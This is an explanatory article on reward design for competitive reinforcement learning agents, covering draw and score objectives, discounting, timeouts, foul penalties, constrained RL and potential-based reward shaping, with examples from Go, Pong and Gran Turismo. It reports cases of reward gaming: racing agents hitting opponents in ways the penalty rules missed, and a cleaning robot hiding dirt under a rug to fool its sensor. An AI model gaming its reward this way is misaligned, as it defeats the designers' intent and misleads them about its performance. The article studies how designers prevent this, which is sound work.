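Longer thinking time produced more draws in every variant, which led Tomašev and colleagues to suggest that all of them may be draws under perfect play. If so, a draw penalty could not produce wins between perfect players. It could only encourage risks that succeed against opponents who make mistakes, and in self-play such opportunities become rarer as the opponent improves. Tomašev and colleagues also report that 89% of games were decisive at a fast no-castling tournament for human players in Chennai in January 2020, compared with about 3% of AlphaZero's no-castling games at one minute a move.

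These experiments changed the rules but kept a draw at 0, so they don't show how AlphaZero would have played if a draw had been worth less than 0.

### Paying less for a point: Pong

An earlier paper, *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015), varied the reward for scoring in the video game Pong while keeping the rules fixed. In Pong, each player moves a paddle to keep a ball from getting past. A separate neural network controlled each paddle and learned to estimate the future reward of each action. Conceding a point always gave a reward of −1. The reward for scoring, ρ, ranged from +1, which makes the game zero-sum, to −1, which penalises both players whenever the ball goes out.

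After 50 training periods of 250,000 time steps each, the agents played ten test games at each setting. The table shows seven of the nine settings.

| Payoff for scoring, ρ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
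| −0.75 | 409.5 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

As ρ fell, rallies first became shorter, and very long ones appeared only at −0.75 and −1, so cooperation did not increase steadily. At those two values, the agents sometimes settled at the edge of the court and hit the ball straight back and forth almost indefinitely. A few such rallies dominate the averages, and the standard deviations are above 500 hits. The smaller differences in the middle of the table deserve little weight, because the ten games at each setting show how much play varied but not how much training runs varied.

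Serving times respond more clearly to the payoffs. The player who has just scored must serve, and if it never chooses to, the agents' occasional random actions restart play after a little over 400 frames on average. At ρ = 0 and below, the agents no longer chose to serve. They can only lose reward or break even once the ball is in play, so not serving is sensible, even at settings meant to encourage long rallies.

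If two equally good players each win half the points, a point is worth an average of (ρ − 1)/2 to each, which is negative whenever ρ is below 1. Unless serving gives an advantage, a player that estimated this correctly would already avoid serving at ρ = 0.75, yet the agents served after 129 frames, probably because their estimates were too optimistic. In the zero-sum version, both networks predicted a future reward of about 0.5 in most situations, although the values for two equal players should average about 0. Tampuu and colleagues attribute this to a known bias of the learning method, and suggest that better estimates might produce cooperation at higher values of ρ. In any zero-sum game, the two sides' estimates for the same position should sum to zero, so designers can check the estimates by adding them.

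A follow-up, *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021), searched for rewards automatically. It trained one Pong player with each of eight simple rewards, which gave 0 or 1 depending on whether the ball was between the paddles or past one of them. When the goal was to prolong play, the search selected a reward function that rewarded both keeping the ball in play and getting it past the opponent, though a designer might have expected the latter to shorten rallies. The search broke ties at random, so this result is suggestive at most.

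### Winning, or winning by a lot

In games with a score, the designer has to decide whether a large win should earn more reward than a narrow one. For example, one move might give a 90% chance of winning by 1 point and a 10% chance of losing by 1, while another gives a 60% chance of winning by 20 and a 40% chance of losing by 5. The expected margins are 0.8 and 10 points, so an agent that maximises its expected margin chooses the second move, which makes it four times as likely to lose. If the agent instead receives +1 for any win and −1 for any loss, the expected rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, so it chooses the first move.

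AlphaGo, DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go, and its successors maximise the chance of winning. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Leela Zero Score* that all winning final positions are therefore equivalent to these programs, which sometimes give away points late in a game. They instead trained a program on the final score difference, on a 9×9 board. After 1.4 million games of self-play, it was about 1,500 rating points weaker than SAI, a comparable program trained on wins and losses. By the standard rating formula, that gap implies less than one win in 5,000 games.

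The score-trained program also lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, despite reaching clearly better positions several times. In balanced positions it repeatedly tried to increase its margin when a narrow win was available, and lost. It also seemed unwilling to sacrifice a few stones for a better result later. Pasqualini and colleagues ran only one such training run and had to change the rules for when the program passes, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other designs. But the way the program lost is what one would expect from training on score.

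KataGo, a Go program developed by David Wu, combines the two objectives. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, defines the value of finishing x points ahead as

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b),

where sign(x) is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the final score that the program expects at the start of each search. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 afterwards. The arctangent curve is steepest near x₀ and flattens on both sides, so the program gains by improving the score in simple, likely ways but gains little from chasing an improbable landslide.

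With c = 0.5, b = 19 and x₀ = 0, the two moves in the example are worth about 0.81 and 0.32, so KataGo would still choose the safer one. Close to the expected score, an extra point is worth at most about 0.017, the same as 0.8 percentage points of winning probability. KataGo will therefore give up some chance of winning for a better score, but only a little for each extra point.

Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which one player starts with an advantage. When one side is far ahead, most moves lead to nearly the same chance of winning, but the score still distinguishes good moves from careless ones. *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, which Wu posted on a Go forum as lightvector, also describes the objective as a win/loss utility plus a score utility.

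KataGo also learns to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board. Wu found in experiments that these predictions speed up learning, because their errors identify which part of the board the network misjudged. A designer can use the score and ownership in this way without making the score part of the payoff.

The same kind of limited bonus would work in the pursuit game. Suppose a capture earns a reward of 1 plus up to 0.2 for the time remaining, and a failed attempt earns 0. A pursuer certain of a slow capture should then try for an immediate one only if the attempt would succeed more than 83% of the time, since 1 / 1.2 is about 0.83.

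### Discounting and stalling

Discounting also rewards speed, but without a fixed limit on how much winning probability an agent will give up for it. Take payoffs of +1 and −1 and a discount factor of 0.999 per step. One plan ends the game at step 100 with a 60% chance of winning, and another ends it at step 700 with a 65% chance. Without discounting the plans are worth 0.2 and 0.3, so the slower one is better. With discounting they are worth

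0.2 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.181 and 0.3 × 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.149,

and the order reverses. In this example the discount factor would have to exceed about 0.9993 for the agent to prefer the plan that wins more often. A discount factor that looks very close to 1 can therefore still change the result in a long game.

The same arithmetic rewards a losing agent for delay. A certain loss is worth about −0.90 at step 100 but only −0.50 at step 700, so the agent gains 0.41 by stalling for 600 steps. It may even accept a lower chance of winning in order to stall. Suppose it can attack at once, with a 20% chance of winning at step 100, or hold out until step 700 with a 10% chance. The attack is worth −0.6 × 0.905, or −0.54, and holding out is worth −0.8 × 0.496, or −0.40, so the agent stalls even though this halves its chance of winning.

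In the pursuit game, the evader is supposed to cause delay. In a board game, delay only prolongs lost positions, so the designer may prefer not to discount rewards. Removing discounting takes away the loser's incentive to stall, but also the winner's incentive to finish. Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero without discounting and note that it would not choose the fastest win. In the chess variant that lets players capture their own pieces, AlphaZero occasionally captured its own queen, mostly in positions it was already winning.

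Discounting also means that adding the same amount to every payoff can change the players' preferences, which it would not do otherwise. Adding 1 to each makes a win worth 2, a draw 1 and a loss 0. A certain loss is then worth 0 whenever it happens, so the losing side gains nothing by stalling. But the two sides' payoffs now sum to 2 at the end of every game, and discounting makes that total worth more the sooner the game ends. The game is therefore no longer zero-sum, and both sides share an interest in finishing early.

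### Is a timeout really an ending?

When an episode reaches its time limit, the designer has to specify a payoff and also whether the learning algorithm should treat the limit as a real ending. Many algorithms learn a value estimate V(s), the future reward they expect from state s. After each step they move this estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state s′:

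target = r + γV(s′).

The target is r alone when an episode really ends, because there is no future reward, but the algorithm keeps the second term, the estimate of future reward, when an episode is truncated.

Suppose the pursuer is close behind the evader when time runs out, the reward for a timeout is 0, and the pursuer's value estimate for this position is 0.7. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0 if the timeout is treated as an ending and 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.693 if it is treated as a truncation. The pursuer learns from the first target that being close behind at the deadline is worthless, and from the second that the position is still good and the episode was merely cut off.

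If the deadline is part of the task, reaching it should count as an ending, and the agent should be able to observe the time left. A pursuer can then learn that the same position is valuable with five seconds left and nearly worthless with a tenth of a second left, and can take more risks towards the end. If it can't observe the time, it gives both situations the same estimate, somewhere between their true values, and so undervalues good positions early in the chase.

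If the limit exists only to keep training episodes short, truncation is the better choice, because the real chase would continue. Truncating at a real deadline is a mistake, because it removes the pressure to finish in time. Suppose the deadline is ten seconds, and a patient approach catches the evader 90% of the time but always takes 15 seconds, while a hurried one catches it within the deadline 50% of the time. Ignoring discounting, a pursuer trained with truncation would tend to prefer the patient approach, which never catches the evader before the deadline.

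Truncation also depends on the quality of the value estimate, since no observed result corrects it where the episode is cut off. In an endless chase with no discounting and no reward along the way, each state's target is the estimate for the next state. Any constant satisfies that rule, so the data do not determine a value. With a discount factor below 1, the only consistent value is 0.

Resignation in board games also ends a game early, and it records a definite loss based on an estimate. Wu had KataGo play its training games to the end instead. When one side's estimated chance of winning stayed below 5% for five turns, the program used less computation on each move and recorded fewer of the positions for training. According to Wu, this takes only slightly more computation than resignation and gives less biased training targets.

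The quadrotor experiment of Sánchez Roncero and colleagues treats timeouts as truncations in training but counts them as evader wins. If time runs out when the pursuer is about to make a capture, the pursuer keeps most of the expected reward, even though the chase counts as a loss in its win rate.

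## Ruling out unwanted ways of winning

An agent can meet the success condition in a way its designer would reject. In the pursuit game, ramming the evader earns the same +1 as a careful capture. The closing-speed factor and the net capture apply only at the moment of contact, but a foul can happen at any point in an episode. Designers can address fouls in four main ways: change the rules so that the act is impossible, end the episode as a loss, subtract a penalty from the reward, or set a limit on how often the act may happen.

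### Making the act impossible

Fanti (2023), in *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, built a game in which agents carry a short-range weapon that does not work on teammates, so no agent has to learn to spare them. Designers can also restrict the controls. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, trained an agent to play the video game Horizon Forbidden West. They blocked button combinations that a casual player could not physically manage, so the agent cannot win through inhuman dexterity.

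A rule of this kind needs no tuning and works from the first episode against every opponent. But a program has to recognise the act when an agent attempts it, which is easy for an attack on a teammate and hard for a reckless overtaking move. The rule must also hold wherever people use the agent. For example, a simulator that lets drones pass through each other makes collisions impossible in simulation, but real drones can still collide.

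### Ending the episode as a loss

Suppose a foul in the pursuit game ends the episode and gives the pursuer −1. If the pursuer would otherwise have won with probability p and lost with probability 1 − p, its expected return was 2p − 1, so the foul lowers it by 2p. That is a drop of 1.8 for a pursuer with a 90% chance of winning but only 0.2 for one with a 10% chance.

If the program detects every foul, even a pursuer that is likely to lose gains nothing by committing one. But suppose the program misses half of all fouls, and an undetected foul would raise a pursuer's chance of winning from 20% to 60%. Fouling then gives it a 30% chance of winning overall, so it should foul.

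Capobianco and colleagues used this tool to keep their agent fighting. The permitted combat area moves with the agent when it advances on its enemy but stays in place when the agent retreats. Leaving the area ends the episode with a penalty of 500, the same as for dying. The agent left the area in 34 of about 21,700 recorded fights and died in 1,243. They report no training run without the rule, so how much it contributed to that result is unknown.

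Ending the episode when an agent commits a forbidden act suits acts that would end a real contest, such as a disqualifying foul, and the designer doesn't have to decide how large a penalty the act deserves. The main drawback is that an unskilled agent fouls constantly early in training, so most of its episodes end before it has learned anything about winning. If the opponent also receives +1 for the foul, it has an incentive to provoke fouls.

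### Charging a penalty

With payoffs of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a foul that raises the chance of winning by x adds 2x to the expected payoff. A penalty of 0.2 therefore deters only fouls that add less than 10 percentage points to the agent's chance of winning. To deter even a foul that turns a certain loss into a certain win, the penalty must exceed 2. If the program detects only one foul in four, the expected penalty falls from 0.2 to 0.05, which deters only fouls that add less than 2.5 percentage points.

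A very large penalty instead makes the pursuer too cautious, because some collisions are accidental. Suppose each close approach carries a 5% risk of an unintended collision and the penalty is 2. The expected penalty is then 0.1 per approach, so the pursuer should avoid any approach that adds less than 5 percentage points to its chance of winning. An opponent can exploit this by steering at the pursuer until the pursuer gives way.

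A penalty is useful because it can vary with the severity of the act and gives the learner immediate feedback without ending the episode. It suits conduct that people tolerate in small amounts, such as contact between cars in motor racing.

### Collision penalties in Gran Turismo Sophy

Sony AI built Gran Turismo Sophy to race against the best human players of the PlayStation driving simulator Gran Turismo Sport. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward for progress along the track and gaining ground on nearby cars, with penalties for leaving the track, hitting walls and colliding with other cars.

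Collisions were the difficult part because racing rules accept some contact, and human referees called stewards decide in context whether a driver deserves a penalty. The game signalled to Sophy when two cars touched, but not who was to blame. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes what the team tried.

| Penalty | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
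| Any collision | Sometimes too cautious: braked near opponents or gave way |
| Any collision, very large | Pulled off the road, waited for the others to pass, then drove alone |
| Only collisions that hand-written rules blamed on the agent | Found ways to hit opponents without a penalty |
| A small penalty for any collision, plus larger ones for serious cases | Competitive, with a few infractions |

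The team wanted to train a classifier to assign blame for collisions, but it had too few labelled examples, so it wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. Every version of the rules had loopholes. Just over a week before the first public race, in July 2021, the agents raced some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. The agents shoved opponents aside and blocked aggressively. The feedback was that stewards would disqualify them from the real event for driving like this.

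The version that raced added together three penalties. A small one applied to any contact. Another applied to rear-end collisions and grew with the square of the speed difference. The third, used on the fastest track, the Circuit de la Sarthe, applied to collisions that were more likely to be the agent's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight. The small penalty closed the loopholes by covering every contact, and the larger ones could punish clear offences without making the agent avoid every nearby car.

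A general penalty had made the early agents timid but no longer did, which Sony AI attributes to better driving and better training opponents. In its comparison of opponents, agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions and scored moderately. Those that trained against accident-prone opponents learned to keep away from other cars and were not competitive. A mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents gave the best results for both collisions and score. The right size for a penalty therefore depends on the training opponents, and a designer who changes them should recheck the penalty.

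Between races, Wurman and colleagues counted "questionable collisions", a rough indicator of possible penalties, and asked test drivers and stewards for their opinion. Agents retrained without parts of the collision penalty were notably more aggressive, and the human judges found them much too unsporting.

In July, the team of four Sophy cars lost to four leading human players by 86 points to 70. Sophy received two collision infractions and a warning, while the humans received one infraction. In October, Sophy won by 104 to 52. At Sarthe, the stewards gave it two penalties for excessive contact and gave the humans one penalty and two warnings. These counts are far too small to show which team drove more cleanly, but they show that the reward penalties reduced fouls to a level that stewards would accept, without eliminating them. The October team also had a larger network, a better training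 regime and better training opponents, so the reward penalties cannot fully account for its success.

Capobianco and colleagues later trained a version of Sophy with a penalty that starts before contact. A user sets a margin of up to 1 metre to the side and 2 metres lengthways, and the penalty depends on how far another car is inside that margin. Distance is easy to measure, so nobody has to assign blame, but there is still a trade-off between winning and avoiding collisions. In five-car races, agents with narrow side margins won more often and collided more often. Those starting at the back gained more places, and those starting in front blocked more aggressively.

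In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reward functions from a written instruction. A second model compared the trained agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and a person commented on the best one before the next round. They report agents competitive with Sophy. Their Sophy baseline still combined a constant collision penalty with one based on an estimate of who was at fault. The method doesn't need a numerical measure of good racing, but it works only as well as the second model recognises fouls.

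### Setting a limit: constrained reinforcement learning

Designers often know how many fouls they would accept, but not how many percentage points of winning chance a foul is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning lets them specify the acceptable number directly. It keeps fouls out of the reward and counts them as a separate cost. The problem is then to find the policy π that

maximises J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

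where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected cost per episode, and d is the limit.

The usual method turns the limit back into a penalty whose size changes during training. The agent maximises

J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d),

where λ, the multiplier, is the current price of one unit of cost. After each round of episodes, the algorithm compares the measured cost Ĉ with the limit and updates the price:

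λ ← max(0, λ + η (Ĉ − d)).

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. λ rises when the agent fouls more often than the limit allows and falls when it fouls less often, but never drops below zero.

Suppose a pursuer meets three kinds of opportunity to foul, each in a separate 10% of episodes. Fouling raises its chance of winning by 5, 15 or 30 percentage points, which is worth 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6 in expected reward. With a fixed penalty of 0.2 per foul, the pursuer takes the two kinds of opportunity worth more than the penalty, so it fouls in 20% of episodes.

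Now suppose the limit is 0.1 fouls per episode, with η = 0.8 and λ starting at 0. At first the pursuer fouls at every opportunity, in 30% of episodes, so λ rises by 0.8 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.16. The least valuable foul is then no longer worth committing, and the rate drops to 20%. Two more updates of 0.08 bring λ to 0.32. At that point the middle foul isn't worth committing either, and the rate settles at the limit of 10%.

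Suppose the evader then improves, and the same fouls become worth 0.24, 0.70 and 0.90. Under the fixed penalty of 0.2, the pursuer now fouls in 30% of episodes. Under the constraint, λ rises to 0.72 in five more updates and the foul rate returns to 10%. This adjustment is the strongest argument for a constraint in adversarial training, where the value of a foul keeps changing as the opponents learn.

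The example assumes that the pursuer adapts fully between updates. A real learner adapts more slowly, so the penalty weight λ can overshoot and the foul rate can swing above and below the limit. If no policy can meet the limit, perhaps because the evader rams the pursuer, λ keeps rising until winning has little effect on the agent's total reward. The agent would then have the same incentive as the Sophy agent that pulled off the road.

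The limit in the example also still allows the most valuable fouls. A constrained agent has reason to use the fouls it is allowed where they help most, which is likely to be at the decisive moments of close games. A designer who objects to those fouls in particular needs to count them more heavily toward the limit or give them a separate limit.

A limit on expected cost does not cap the cost of any single episode. An average of 0.1 fouls per episode can mean ten fouls in one episode out of every hundred and none in the rest. If even one such episode is unacceptable, the designer needs a hard cap per episode, which the game can enforce by blocking further fouls or ending the episode once the agent reaches the cap.

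Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, works out this difference for a single cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a cheap sensor cannot tell the two apart. Osei defines the cost as the number of pieces of dirt that the robot covers, plus one if it ends the episode still carrying a piece. For every episode,

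sensor reward = dirt delivered + cost,

where the sensor reward is the increase in cells that look clean. A hard cap of K on the cost therefore guarantees that the robot delivers at least the sensor reward minus K, every time. A penalty that only keeps the average cost low gives no such guarantee.

Osei's experiment used a fixed multiplier of 2 rather than an adjustable one or a hard cap. Without the penalty, the robot covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. With the penalty, it covered none and delivered two of four, though it picked up a third that it never delivered. The revised training also included demonstrations of honest cleaning and ran for 800 episodes instead of 500, so the penalty may not explain the whole improvement.

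An agent that meets the limit in training may also exceed it against a new opponent. The multiplier is used only during training, so the finished policy doesn't adjust when fouls become more frequent. In the pursuit example, if a new evader creates the most valuable opportunity in 40% of episodes instead of 10%, the same pursuer fouls in 40% of episodes. Designers should therefore test a constrained agent against opponents that try to provoke fouls.

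A simpler option is to apply the limit after training, when choosing which saved version of the agent to keep. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) did this for an agent that drives from camera images, setting the limit at the worst human collision time recorded in the study. The selected version stayed below that limit but spent more time in collisions than the human champion, which the limit allowed.

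### Adjustable weights: Coachable Agents

Choosing a penalty by trial and error normally means retraining the agent for every value. Capobianco and colleagues avoid this by training one policy for a whole range of weights. Their reward is

r = r_task + θ₁r₁ + θ₂r₂ + …

The task reward consists mainly of a bonus for damaging the enemy and a penalty for the agent's death. Each of the other terms measures one style of play, such as damage from traps, and its weight θ controls how much that style matters. The policy observes the weights, which vary between training episodes, so it learns how to play at each setting. A user can change the weights after training, even in the middle of a fight.

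In Horizon Forbidden West, the agent learned 18 adjustable styles. Capobianco and colleagues tested five training runs in 57,000 fights against 19 types of game-controlled machine. Winning meant destroying the machine, whichever style the user requested.

How much an agent's win rate falls when a way of winning is ruled out depends on how good the alternatives are. Prescribing a single method can reduce the win rate much more than prohibiting one. As the weight on melee, which here means fighting with a spear, went up, the win rate fell from nearly 1.0 to 0.4. A separate table gives a win rate of 0.83 at about 95% of the maximum weight, where melee accounted for 90% of the damage, and the paper does not explain the gap between the two figures. Left to itself, the agent did most of its damage with the Skykiller, a weapon that throws explosive spikes, and won 99.8% of its fights. A negative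 weight on that weapon made it switch to others, and it still won 97%.

Three of the styles rewarded the agent for removing a machine's parts, such as its weapons or shields, which resembles asking it to disable an opponent instead of wearing it down. The agent removed about twice as many parts as in other styles. However, the reward counted a part as removed whether it was detached or destroyed, so the agent used the Skykiller's explosives to blow off several parts at once. To encourage a gentler method, a designer needs a reward that distinguishes it from the violent one.

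A style reward can also compete with winning. The agent ran out of time in 57 of 1,140 fights against the weakest machine, which it could easily have destroyed. Capobianco and colleagues think parts were worth so much more reward than the machine's health that the agent kept chasing the machine, looking for the perfect shot.

### How the ending rule changed violence in a survival game

Fanti's experiments suggest that the rule for ending an episode can discourage violence even without penalizing it. Agents in a walled room have to stay inside a shrinking safe zone, and they can collect items that restore their health and attack each other. Fanti varied the rewards and the ending rule, and trained each version for 10 million steps, first with two agents playing for themselves and then with two teams of two.

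| Rewards | Episode ends when | Two single agents | Two teams of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 per step alive | All are dead | Did not seek each other out, but almost always attacked when in range | Attacked when in range |
| +1 per step alive, −1 per step dead | One agent or team is left | Stopped attacking each other; kills almost vanished | Attacked when in range |
| As above, plus 100 for a kill and −100 for dying | One agent or team is left | Inconsistent: some early kills, some episodes without contact | Attacked when in range, but did not seek fights |

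Fanti ran the middle setting with and without movable boxes in the room. The single agents became peaceful in both cases, although they still attacked the boxes when there were any.

The ending rule probably explains this. In the middle setting, killing the only opponent ends the episode, so the killer gives up +1 for every step that would have followed. With Fanti's discount factor of 0.99, another 100 steps of life are worth about 63. In the first setting, the episode continues after a kill, so the killer loses no future reward and has one fewer possible attacker. Leaving kills unrewarded was therefore not enough to prevent them, but the agents stopped killing when each had something to gain from the other's survival.

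The bonus of 100 for a kill did not make the agents determined fighters either. A fight that ends in either a kill or the agent's own death is worth 200p − 100, where p is the chance of winning. This is worth more than another 100 peaceful steps only if p is above about 82%. Fanti also concludes that avoiding early fights was the better strategy under these rewards.

Teams kept fighting under the same ending rule. Killing one of two opponents does not end the episode, so the attacker loses less by killing. Fanti suggests the shared reward as a cause, since it does not immediately fall when a teammate dies, and says chance may also have played a part. The peace between single agents could also be temporary. They stopped attacking but did not keep their distance, and Fanti expects that fighting could return with more training on the last phase of the game, when the safe zone becomes too small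 to share.

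## Adding intermediate rewards

An agent can learn from winning only if it sometimes wins. At the start of training it acts almost at random, and in many games random play rarely meets the success condition. Designers deal with this in three ways. They add a shaping reward for progress and keep it throughout training, they add one and gradually remove it, or they leave the reward unchanged and start the agent in positions from which winning is easy.

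### Why a win/loss reward can fail to start learning

Suppose an untrained pursuer captures the evader in one episode out of 10,000 and learns from batches of 1,000 episodes. About 90% of the batches then contain no capture. If every episode in such a batch ends in a timeout, every return is 0, and the returns don't distinguish better actions from worse ones.

Even when every game has a winner, a single reward at the end gives the learning algorithm little information. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online strategy game in which two players expand their territory on a grid and try to capture each other's base. The training games averaged about 730 turns, and each player received only +1 or −1 at the end. The algorithm must infer from many such games which of the hundreds of moves mattered.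 This is called the credit assignment problem.

Games that depend on motor skills are harder still. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated humanoids in several contests, including a penalty shootout, in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. An untrained kicker, which cannot yet walk, would have to reach the ball and send it past a defender to score by chance. Rounds in video fighting games are short, but Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) found in *FightLadder* that their baseline algorithms still could not learn to play well from a win/loss reward alone.

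### Potential-based shaping

An obvious shaping reward for the pursuer is 1 for every step that brings it closer to the evader. If retreats are not penalized, a pursuer that alternates between approaching and retreating for 100 steps earns 50. A capture earns only 1, so the pursuer gets far more reward from oscillating than from capturing the evader.

The remedy is to charge for lost progress at the same rate. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a general way to do this for a single agent. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that indicates how promising each state is, and pays the agent for changes in it. For a step from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

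F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potential Φ is minus the distance to the evader, measured in steps, and the discount factor γ is 1, then moving one step closer adds 1 to the reward and moving one step away subtracts 1. Oscillating for 100 steps therefore adds zero in total.

The same cancellation happens along any path. For an episode that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T after T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

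(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the potential is zero in every terminal state, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state and not on the agent's actions.

Individual shaping rewards can still seem to reward doing nothing. With γ = 0.99, a pursuer that hovers 5 steps from the evader has a potential of −5 and receives 0.99 × (−5) + 5 = 0.05 per step. If it hovers forever, its discounted shaping rewards add up to 5. But a pursuer that starts in the same place and captures the evader receives the same total, plus the capture reward. A designer should therefore check a shaping reward over whole episodes rather than step by step.

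### The theorem for games

The 1999 result covered one agent in a fixed environment. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) extended it to stochastic games with any number of players, zero-sum or not. Each player i can have its own potential Φᵢ, which must be zero in terminal states.

The theorem has two directions. The first, sufficiency, is that if every player's shaping reward has the potential-based form, the shaped game has the same Nash equilibria as the original. Devlin and Kudenko published a similar result in the same year, while the article by Lu and colleagues was under review, but Lu and colleagues say that Devlin and Kudenko proved only sufficiency.

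Sufficiency follows from the telescoping sum. From any state s, shaping changes player i's expected return by −Φᵢ(s), whatever the players do. Subtracting the same number from every policy's value doesn't change how the policies rank, so each player's best responses, and therefore the equilibria, stay the same. A designer can therefore shape only the pursuer's reward. The rewards at each step no longer sum to zero, but the equilibria are still those of the original zero-sum game.

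The second direction, necessity, is that if a shaping reward does not have this form, there may be a game in which it changes the equilibrium. Lu and colleagues construct one with three states, in which only one player's choice matters. That player can go from the first state to the third directly or through the second. Suppose the shaping reward gives 4 more in total for the indirect route, while the real task gives 2 for the direct route and nothing for the indirect one. The player should take the direct route, but the indirect route gives 2 more in the shaped game. Whenever two routes between the same states receive different total shaping rewards, a designer could construct a task reward small enough for the difference to reverse the right choice.

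The potential-based form is necessary only for a guarantee that holds across all possible games. A bonus without this form may be harmless in a particular chase, for instance because it is tiny compared with the reward for a capture. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, so the designer has to test it.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem compares equilibria and does not cover how quickly a learner will approach one. Lu and colleagues identify the ideal potential as the player's own equilibrium value V\*(s), the return it can expect from each state when everyone plays optimally. With this potential, the immediate shaped reward shows how good an action is, so the learner does not need to look further ahead. But knowing V\* would mean having already solved the game, so in practice designers have to guess the potential.

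A poorly chosen potential can slow learning. If a wall separates the pursuer from the evader, a distance potential penalizes the pursuer for every step of the detour around it. The shaping rewards still cancel out by the end of the episode, but an inexperienced learner may give up the detour long before then.

A game may also have several equilibria, and shaping can influence which one the players reach. Which one they reach matters less in a zero-sum game, where all equilibria have the same expected payoff, although equilibrium policies can still differ in how well they exploit a weak opponent. In a general-sum game, different equilibria can have different payoffs.

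*Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a potential to change how agents play. In a simulated football game, a model trained to match pictures with text compares an image of the pitch with an instruction such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". The closer the match, the higher the potential. The paper reports a higher win rate and more humanlike play, and proves that the added reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. These results are compatible only if the instruction led the learner to a different one of several good policies, or to a different point on the way to one, without making teamwork more valuable.

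The guarantee fails if the potential is not zero when the episode ends. Suppose the pursuer's potential rises from 0 at the start to 0.9 when it is close behind the evader. Unless the final step's reward subtracts this 0.9, a pursuer that shadows the evader until time runs out keeps it, although the task reward for a timeout is 0.

When an episode is truncated, the designer should keep the real potential at the cut-off instead of setting it to zero. The learning algorithm's estimate of future reward there already accounts for the shaping reward that will be deducted later, so setting the potential to zero would penalize the agent twice for the same progress.

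The shaping formula must use the same discount factor γ as the learner. In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) used 1.0 for shaping and 0.95 for learning in most of their experiments, and they note that this breaks the guarantee. In the loop, with a shaping discount of 1.0, an approach earns a reward of 1 and the following retreat earns −1, but the learner discounts the retreat to −0.95. Each cycle is therefore worth 0.05 when it begins, and 100 steps of oscillation are worth about 0.51 instead of zero. More generally, the mismatch slightly rewards the agent for every step it spends in a state with a high potential.

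Ritz and colleagues consider the practical effect of mismatched discount factors negligible in their cooperative simulation, where up to eight agents carry items between the machines of a factory. This is weak evidence for other settings, because the run that used matching discount factors also differed in its task and number of agents. Their rewards also consisted entirely of changes in a potential, with no separate task reward for the theorem's guarantee to cover. Using the same discount factor in both places has no downside, so there is little reason to risk a mismatch.

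### Rewards that fade away

A shaping reward does not need the potential-based form if the designer removes it before the end of training. Bansal and colleagues did this in 2017 for four contests between simulated bodies: a race to opposite goals, a blocking game, sumo wrestling and the penalty shootout. Winning was worth 1,000 and losing −1,000. In the early part of training, the agents also received what the paper calls an exploration reward at every step. It combined terms such as distance to the goal, forward speed and staying upright with costs for effort and impacts. The reward at step t was

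rₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)R at the last step, and rₜ = αsₜ at every other step,

where sₜ is the exploration reward and R the reward for the result. The weight α fell steadily to zero. If it starts at 1, winning is worth nothing at first, and the agents only learn to move. In a typical run the exploration reward was active for about 10% to 15% of training.

The agents learned to tackle, duck, block and feint, although the exploration reward had no term for any of these. Bansal and colleagues also trained agents without phasing out the exploration reward, and report that this affected the behaviour the agents learned.

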